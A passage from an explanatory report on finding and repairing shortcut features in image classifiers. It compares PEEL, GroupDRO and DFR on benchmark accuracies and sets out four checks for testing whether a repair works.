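| Method | Needs group labels | *Waterbirds* | *UrbanCars* | Blond hair (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
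| GroupDRO | Yes | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | Yes | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| PEEL, exact edits | No | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not available |
| PEEL, generated edits | No | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

PEEL did better than both methods that use group labels when its edits were exact, but worse than both on all three datasets when the edits were generated. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the automatic check changed the kind of background. Alavi concludes that the image editor limits the method, rather than the search for shortcuts. An engineer who already has group labels would do better with DFR on these datasets.

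Generator artefacts are harder to see. If an engineer adds 500 generated pictures of bees on feeders and no other generated pictures, any texture peculiar to the generator occurs only with the label "bee" and becomes a new spurious feature. The classifier may then label the generated pictures perfectly by recognising the texture, but still label photographs of bees on feeders "hummingbird". The risk is real, since the classifier trained only on Flux-dev's pictures did very badly on photographs.

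Spreading the generated pictures evenly across classes, as Casper and colleagues did with their attacks, removes this clue. An engineer can also pass ordinary photographs of every class through the generator without requesting an edit, and add the results to the training data.

### How to test a repair

A sound test of a repair would include four checks:

- **New real images.** The repaired model should do better on real photographs that contain the named feature and played no part in the diagnosis or the retraining. This would expose a model that had learned the generator's texture.
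- **A fresh attack.** The engineer should run the search again on the repaired model, with as much computing time as before. The old patches are no substitute, because the search fitted them to the old weights. The new search should cover other features too, in case another shortcut has taken over.
- **Unaffected classes.** Accuracy should hold up on classes that were not part of the repair, especially those where the suppressed feature is common or useful.
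- **Overall accuracy.** The engineer should measure this on images in their natural proportions, since an average over equal groups can hide a loss in the largest one.

A control helps with all four. If the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs gives the same improvement, the diagnosis added nothing.

The Berlin group's extended study passes the first check, because it tested repaired classifiers on real, held-out photographs. But some of its gains rest on very few pictures. The classifier of freight and passenger cars misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks in view. Correcting the freight car error would raise average group accuracy by about 0.9 points, and correcting the passenger car error would raise it by about 1.5. The reported gain was 0.8 points.

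The repair of a fireboat classifier is more convincing. The researchers had filtered its training photographs to make it rely on water jets. After retraining, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a jet, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one, so the repair did not reduce accuracy where the shortcut had helped. However, the task had only two classes, so there were no other classes to check for harm. The main results also don't include a search for new shortcuts after the repair.

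PEEL comes closer to passing the second check because it repeats its search after each round of training. On the birds with watermarks, the second search found nothing new. This is weaker evidence than a fresh attack would give, since the search covers only the candidate edits on its list, and Alavi did not run a second round with generated edits. Alavi reports average accuracy and, for composite pictures built from separate parts, accuracy for every combination of misleading cues. But PEEL's best results come from these composites. On the ordinary photographs of CelebA, retraining with generated edits gave 42.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

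Therefore, neither study passes the whole test. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run all four checks on a repaired 1,000-class ImageNet classifier, although most of the attacks were developed on classifiers of that kind.
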